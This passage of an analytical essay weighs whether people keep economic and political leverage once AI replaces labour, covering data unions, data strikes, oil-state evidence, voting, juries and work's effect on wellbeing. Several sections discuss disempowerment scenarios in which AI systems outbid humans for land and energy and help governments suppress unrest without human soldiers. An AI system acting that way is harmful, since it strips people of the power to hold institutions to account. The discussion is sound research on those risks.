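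How much a union is worth to its members depends on how many people stay outside it. Suppose 9,000 of the pollster's 10,000 respondents form a union. The other 1,000 would give a standard error of 1.58 points, so the union's answers are worth up to $108,000 to the client, or $12 a member. If 2,500 people stay outside, each of the 7,500 members could get at most $6.67. Both amounts are better than $2.50, but a company that can get a decent sample elsewhere will not pay much to complete it.

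A union can also benefit its members without earning them any money. In the pricing example with 1,000 customers, the firm's use of the data costs each customer about $18.77, or nearly $18,800 in total. Customers sell their data for 3.75 cents each only because refusing alone would not protect them. A union would reject any offer that didn't cover the total loss, and the firm would offer at most $12,513, so no sale would take place. The members would be better off than if they had sold individually.

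Nonrivalry is a harder problem for a union. A union can't withhold information that is already public, and Vincent and colleagues note that AI companies have trained on scraped and sometimes pirated work, and on the output of one another's models. Vincent and colleagues want information producers to prevent this, which would probably be easier for future medical records than for newspaper articles already published. A union would also have to stop its members from revealing the same facts when they shop or search, and few people would give up search engines for $12.

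Competition law is another obstacle, because a group of sellers agreeing on a price can look like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues ask regulators for a safe harbour, a rule that such bargaining is legal, but admit that this could create unhealthy labour cartels. They also want better methods for tracing how particular data affect a model. These would help a union know what to ask for, but a company could also use them to identify members whose data it doesn't need.

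Their strongest argument is that people may stop producing new reporting and research if AI companies take its value, even though losing any one article would hardly matter. A union could negotiate payment for maintaining the whole supply, which people selling their work individually can't do. That might support a profession such as journalism, but it is much less likely to support everybody who has answered a survey.

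Acemoglu and colleagues suggest a different remedy, in which a mediator removes what each person's data reveals about others before the platform sees it. Bob could then sell his data without exposing Ann, and his sale would no longer lower the price of hers. However, the platform would learn less from each set of data it bought, and the mediator can't make an additional answer more valuable or stop people from revealing their tastes through what they buy.

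Restrepo suggests a universal income for an economy where nearly all income goes to the owners of compute, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing what it earns. Neither policy would require pricing what a person knows.

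## Whether people's standing depends on labour, on information or on neither

A universal income depends on a government's willingness to keep paying it. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that governments and companies have provided for people largely because they needed their work. A government that lives on income tax gains from good schools because educated workers earn more and pay more tax. Silicon Valley companies cooked their programmers' meals and did their laundry because a competitor might otherwise have hired them away. If AI does the work, spending on schools and employee benefits like these will no longer bring in enough money to cover its cost.

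Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without supposing that any AI rebels. They think people keep institutions working in their interest partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking and boycotting companies, and partly by being necessary. A state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars. Even a dictator needs secret policemen, who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that being necessary matters more than voting, and that people overlook this because they have always been necessary.

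In their milder scenario, people stay well off through share ownership or a basic income but lose their say in the economy's direction. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts like this assume uninterrupted technological progress. They also require AI to replace nearly everybody, because a government that still depended on a third of its citizens' work would have some reason to educate them.

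Lost tax revenue could slow the process at first. According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), about a third of the cost of employing someone goes to tax. On a job that costs $60,000, that is $20,000. If an AI does the job for $10,000 and the employer pays 20% tax on the $50,000 saved, the government gets only $10,000, so it has a reason to resist automation or tax it. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, urges governments to act before they lose their incentive to serve citizens. But the tax could also hasten that loss, because it could pay for a universal income while making the government less dependent on the people who receive it.

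### Evidence from oil states

Some governments already get most of their money without much help from their citizens. Drago and Laine put oil's share of Saudi Arabia's public revenue at about 75%. Political scientists call such countries rentier states, and many studies have found that resource wealth is associated with worse health and education, a pattern economists call the resource curse. *Position* even claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

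That is hard to reconcile with Oman's record. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, and both came to have a long-serving autocrat and about $8,000 a year in resource income per person. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109.

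Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats rulers face. An organised mass movement that wants to take over the central government gives a ruler a reason to win support with schools and clinics, and oil money lets him do so without cutting the army's budget. A separatist movement gives him much less reason, because better clinics rarely satisfy people who want their own state. In a statistical comparison, oil states that faced a threat to the central government had secondary-school enrolment 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than oil states that did not. The results for primary schools were mixed.

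They also find a flaw in much of the evidence for the resource curse. Most studies compare oil states with other countries that have the same income per head. Suppose a country would have an income of $5,000 a head without oil and has $25,000 with it. These studies compare it with countries that reached $25,000 by other means, perhaps over generations, and its hospitals look worse. A few studies avoid this by controlling only for conditions before the oil, and they find that resources improved people's lives on average.

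So rulers don't always neglect people whose work they can do without. But if Eibl and Hertog are right, ordinary Omanis benefited because they might have supported a revolution, and AI could remove that danger too. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could let governments predict unrest and stop it early, using automated forces in place of soldiers who might change sides. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare systems to last once they exist, partly because cutting them gives opponents a cause, but that reason is much weaker if opponents are no longer dangerous.

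Norway is a more hopeful exception. It was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine accept that good government can break the curse, but doubt that many countries could copy Norway. Oil also supplies only about 30% of Norway's public revenue, so the government still needs taxpayers. There is no example yet of what happens to a democracy that needs hardly anyone's work.

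### Whether information could replace labour as leverage

Dock workers once had a great deal of bargaining power because they could refuse to work, and nobody could unload a ship just by watching how they did it. Each ship took new work to unload, and a few dockers couldn't unload every ship in the country.

Information can give people the same kind of power only if it meets four similar conditions. People must be able to withhold it. Those who want it must be unable to get it by observing people. They must also be unable to copy it after people have supplied it once and keep using the copy. And it must be impossible for a few people to supply it on behalf of everyone.

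| What people supply | Can they withhold it? | Is it safe from observation? | Is it needed afresh each time? | Does it take many people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock work before machines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A shop manager's knowledge of the area | Yes | Less and less | Partly, as it goes out of date | Yes, one for each area |
| A data labeller's judgement | Yes | Mostly | No | No |
| A doctor's check of a new AI diagnosis | Yes | Mostly | Until AI learns from the checks | No, a few specialists may do |
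| A survey respondent's opinion | Yes | Partly | When opinions change | No, a sample will do |
| A patient's wishes about an operation | Yes, at their own expense | Partly | Yes | Yes, each patient's own |

Expert checkers come fairly close to meeting the conditions, so a small profession of them might bargain successfully. But the last condition prevents the rest of the population from joining them.

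Patients' wishes meet more of the conditions than anything else in the table except dock work, yet they are almost useless as a threat. A patient who refuses to tell a hospital what she wants harms mainly herself. The hospital suffers only if it cares about her, or if somebody will punish it for treating her badly. Information about people's wishes is valuable to a government that wants to serve them, but it can't make a government want to. (In the off-switch game, too, the robot defers to a person because it already has the goal of doing what is best for them.)

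A government that doesn't care about its citizens may still want to know whether they are about to revolt. The citizens then have information the government badly needs, and good reason to hide it. But the government can use surveillance to try to get that information without their cooperation.

### Strikes and refusals to share data

*Data Leverage* (2020) uses the term data strike for people withholding or deleting their data to put pressure on a company. It suggests that organisers could predict a strike's effect from learning curves, which describe how a system's performance depends on how much data it has. Suppose a factory's output is proportional to the number of workers who turn up, and a recommendation system's error depends on the number of people, n, whose data it has:

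error ∝ n^(−0.1)

| Share who refuse | Fall in the factory's output | Rise in the system's error if they delete their data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 7% |
| 90% | 90% | 26% |

Refusing to supply new data has even less effect. If the company has ten years of data and everybody refuses for a year, the system's error ends up only about 1% higher than it would have been. The company can keep using its old data, whereas a factory can't run for a year on the previous year's labour.

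This assumes that old data stay useful. A navigation app that detects traffic jams from drivers' phones would be much worse within an hour if all the drivers turned off location sharing. Data strikes are therefore most promising where information goes out of date quickly and nobody else has it, though a city with roadside cameras could still sell the app much of what it needs.

A data strike has the advantage that nobody loses a day's pay. *Data Leverage* also suggests recruiting heavy users, whose data can have a disproportionate influence on a system. That would make a strike more effective, but it gives the power to them. Bargaining by data unions has the same weakness when the company can get a decent sample from people outside the union.

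*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes that assemblies of users decide collectively whether to consent to data collection. It argues that people rarely know how data they share today will affect them later, because each act of collection seems trivial until a company combines the data. An assembly could study these effects more carefully than someone clicking "accept". But a company that could manage without the assembly's data, or take them anyway, would obey a refusal only if the law required it to. The members' power would then come from a right to refuse rather than from how much their data improved the system.

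### When an answer is also a decision

The same distinction applies to voting. Some defences of elections treat votes as information. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority can be much more reliable than the individual voters in it. If each of 1,001 voters has an independent 51% chance of picking the better of two options, the majority will be right about 74% of the time, and with 10,001 voters this rises to about 98%. By this reasoning, a model that was right 99% of the time ought to replace the voters. If the purpose of an election is to find out what people want, a very accurate model of their preferences ought to replace them too.

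But an election also decides something. A ballot counts because a rule obliges officials to count it, whatever the voter knows. A digital twin might predict how someone will vote, but the voter can still change their mind before election day or vote the other way to spite the forecast. If the government counted predictions instead of ballots, voters would lose their power over the result. Some of it would pass to whoever chose the model and wrote its prompts, because reasonable choices about how to simulate respondents can change their answers a great deal.

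*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* cites an argument by Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari that efficiency can't substitute for democratic legitimacy. Lazar and Pascal take a similar view, asking whether democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI at all. They say the public must help decide this soon or may lose the chance. Even an accurate forecast of the public's answer would not be a decision by the public.

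Consent to surgery works in much the same way. Suppose a model predicts with 99% accuracy whether patients will agree to an operation, and a hospital operates, without asking, on 1,000 patients for whom the model predicts "yes". About ten of them would have refused. The other 990 would have agreed, but they never did, and many would be angry that nobody asked. The prediction is good evidence of what patients want, but only the patients can give permission.

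Jury service is partly about information, because jurors have to work out what happened. If a machine were much better at this, the case for using jurors to establish the facts would be weak. Juries also stop the state from deciding alone whom to punish. A government could choose how lenient to make an AI judge, but it has much less control over twelve people picked by lot. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes that similar bodies help oversee AGI, with separate juries for safety, the economy and rights, and a public record of every hearing and vote.

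This could give the public as a whole real power without giving most individuals a role. If a country of 50 million adults filled 1,000 places a year, each adult would have about a 0.1% chance of serving over sixty years. That equal chance may be fair, but almost nobody could make a living from serving.

Laws that require human oversight of AI can also serve either purpose. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. An overseer who is there to catch mistakes needs to correct more than they introduce. An official who has to review 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and if they approve them all, the approvals contain no information.

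The official might still be useful because they can refuse to carry out a cruel policy, or because a court can hold them responsible. Those are good reasons to have a person in the post, but not a person who always says yes. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies that keep strict oversight to lose business to those that don't, which would give companies a financial reason to lobby for weaker oversight rules.

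Pensioners and many disabled people do no paid work and still have a full vote, which shows that democracies don't make each person's rights depend on their own labour. But any right depends on someone to enforce it, and these people share their rights with millions of workers whom the government needs. Their example is therefore less reassuring about a country where hardly anybody works.

### Demand for things that people make

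People might keep some economic power if customers insist on dealing with humans. In his essay *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas gives the example of Starbucks. He calls this part of the economy the relational sector, and on the Dwarkesh Podcast he defined it as goods and services whose value depends partly on a human having been involved. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality, art and craft.

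Imas expects the relational sector to grow as AI makes other things cheaper. Suppose a household spends $40,000 a year on things that machines can make and $10,000 on human services. If the price of the machine-made things falls by 75%, the household can buy the same amount for $10,000 and has $30,000 left over. If it spends half of that on human services, they rise from 20% to 50% of its budget.

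The share of American workers in farming similarly fell from about 40% in 1900 to under 2% now, because people spent their growing incomes on other things. Imas cites research in which rising incomes account for more than 75% of such shifts and changing prices account for the rest. He also notes that the richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and that the difference is greater for things like restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

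But the household in the example still has $50,000 to spend, which it might not have if it lived on wages. Imas accepts that labour's share of income may fall and claims only that it will not fall to zero.

The economist Philip Trammell, replying in the comments on the essay, doubted that we can learn much about the future by comparing rich and poor households today. He pointed out that the rich have always spent more on human performers, and that people are now hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages. Yet the share of income spent on performers is still close to zero, presumably because inventors keep creating other things to buy, such as televisions.

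This objection is strong in the case of performers. Imas can reply that education, care, hospitality and similar work employ nearly 50 million Americans. But machines can't yet do much of that work, so the number doesn't show how many customers would still want a person if machines could do it.

Experiments by Imas and Graelin Mandel give some evidence that human origin matters. People bid for art prints described as having different amounts of AI involvement. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made prints but only 21% to that of AI-generated ones. This is good evidence about rare objects, but most of what people buy isn't rare.

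*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a more direct test with 1,025 people in three studies. In the first, 296 participants designed simple computer games by sending instructions to an AI coding agent. They had three rounds to improve each game and could play it between rounds. A language model also designed games, but it sent the same agent a single instruction and could not try the result. Participants then said how much they would pay to play a new game instead of the plain version it was based on, and the experiment used real money.

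Customers offered an average of $0.47 for the AI's games and $0.37 for other participants' games. The researchers then recruited 180 people with creative jobs, including 51 from the games industry, and 549 new customers. The professionals' games also did worse than the AI's, by 0.16 standard deviations. Before seeing the AI's idea, the amateurs had expected their own games to sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and the professionals had expected 17 cents more.

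The premium customers offered for the AI's games didn't clearly change when they were told who had designed each game. It was 6.8 cents when they didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did.

The experiment is fairly strong evidence against the idea that people will always know best what other people like. Designers and customers in the first study were the same people, so designers could consult their own tastes, and they still lost to a model that could not test its work. The experiment is weaker evidence about demand for things made by people. An AI wrote the code for every game, so customers could never choose a game that a person had made alone. They also played for only about a minute and never met the designer. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that getting to know a producer might matter more than reading a label, as it may for a customer whose barista remembers her name.

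### Whether people need work

The designers in the experiment valued the job as well as the money. About 81% were at least moderately proud of their games, and 71.5% would pay for a link to keep or share one. If AI took over the job, customers would get better games, but the designers would lose something that national income doesn't measure.

Many people think that losing work would be harmful even if everyone had enough money. In an American poll cited in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), 67% of respondents said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. The paper reviews research on people who already live without ordinary jobs, or could afford to.

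Research on unemployment supports the majority view in the poll. When people lose their jobs, their mental health and life satisfaction fall by more than the loss of income can explain. After factory closures in Denmark, which has a generous welfare system, workers who lost their jobs had a 79% higher death rate that year and still had an 11% higher rate twenty years later. But some research finds that unemployed people feel about as good from day to day as people with jobs, because they spend more time on leisure.

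Studies of lottery winners seem to support it too. In American and Swedish studies, between 85% and 89% of winners kept working, even though the average prize in one study was $7.2 million. But many Swedish winners cut their hours or took weeks of unpaid leave. The winners already had jobs and friends who worked, and some prizes were too small to retire on. The results show that most people don't want to give up work completely, but not that they would be worse off if they did.

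Retirees are the best counterexample to the view that people's standing depends on labour. More than 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives. In one study, about 70% of people were roughly as happy after they stopped working as before, about 25% became less happy and then recovered, and about 5% became steadily happier. The study included only people who lived for at least eight years after retiring, so it may slightly overstate how happy retirees are. But retirement speeds up cognitive decline, and the 20–30% of retirees who feel forced to retire do worse than those who choose to.

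A German study separated the effect of not working from the effect of the stigma attached to it. Unemployed people became noticeably more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age, because they were no longer expected to have a job. They still had none, and their income and daily routine hardly changed. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23% at the age when people could retire.

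The psychologist Marie Jahoda thought that work gives people five things besides money: a timetable, company, status, regular activity and a shared purpose. An Australian study of unemployed people found that money trouble was the best predictor of distress, but that status, purpose and a timetable also mattered. People can get some of these things outside work. Older adults who volunteer even an hour or two a week tend to be healthier and more satisfied, especially if they feel appreciated. A hospital visitor may need patients to be glad to see her, but she doesn't need to be better company than any machine.

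The evidence suggests that people need money, respect and some choice about how they live more than they need a job. Chan and colleagues conclude that a basic income would not be enough, because it replaces only the money. That is plausible, but they left out studies of basic income itself, and nearly all their evidence comes from societies where most adults work. Unemployment hurts less when a person's partner or neighbours are also out of work, so its stigma might fade if AI replaced almost all workers. If AI replaced only a third of them, those people might suffer much as the unemployed do now.

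### Worth without usefulness

An essay on the blog noperator objects to defending people's value by the quality of their work, because the defence fails once AI does the work better. It recommends just saying "Humans are valuable". It quotes a papal encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which holds that human dignity does not depend on a person's abilities. Catholic Climate Covenant's *Summary Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) explains that the encyclical bases this dignity on the belief that God created people in his image, so it comes before any judgement of how productive they are.

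The idea that people matter whatever they contribute doesn't require religion. Immanuel Kant held that people have a dignity that nothing can replace, unlike things with a price, which can be exchanged for an equivalent. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* defines value by what helps people and communities flourish, so on its account an economy exists for people's sake whether or not they contribute to it. Most people already accept something like this about babies and people with severe dementia, who aren't expected to provide useful information in return for care.

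This view is the only one here that no improvement in AI can refute, but it leaves open how people would get an income. Raising the money may be the easier part of providing one. In the earlier example of an economy with AGI, 10,000 units of compute earned 2,500, while each of the 100 workers earned 1. A 10% tax on compute's earnings would give each worker another 2.5, if it didn't discourage investment too much.

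The harder problem is what people could do if the payments stopped, since someone can be valued by a government or a partner and still be unable to manage without them. Chan and colleagues describe how Gulf governments cut subsidies after oil prices fell in the 2010s, and often responded to public protest with repression. They also cite research finding that women with their own income were better able to leave an unhappy marriage.

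Someone who believes in equal worth therefore has reason to want arrangements that are hard to reverse, such as a share for every citizen in a public fund or a constitutional right to an income. People would be wise to secure these while governments still need their work. Kulveit and colleagues point out, however, that states have seized property and revoked rights before. A widespread belief in human worth would offer some protection, because human officials and soldiers who shared it might refuse orders to do this, but only while the government still needed them.
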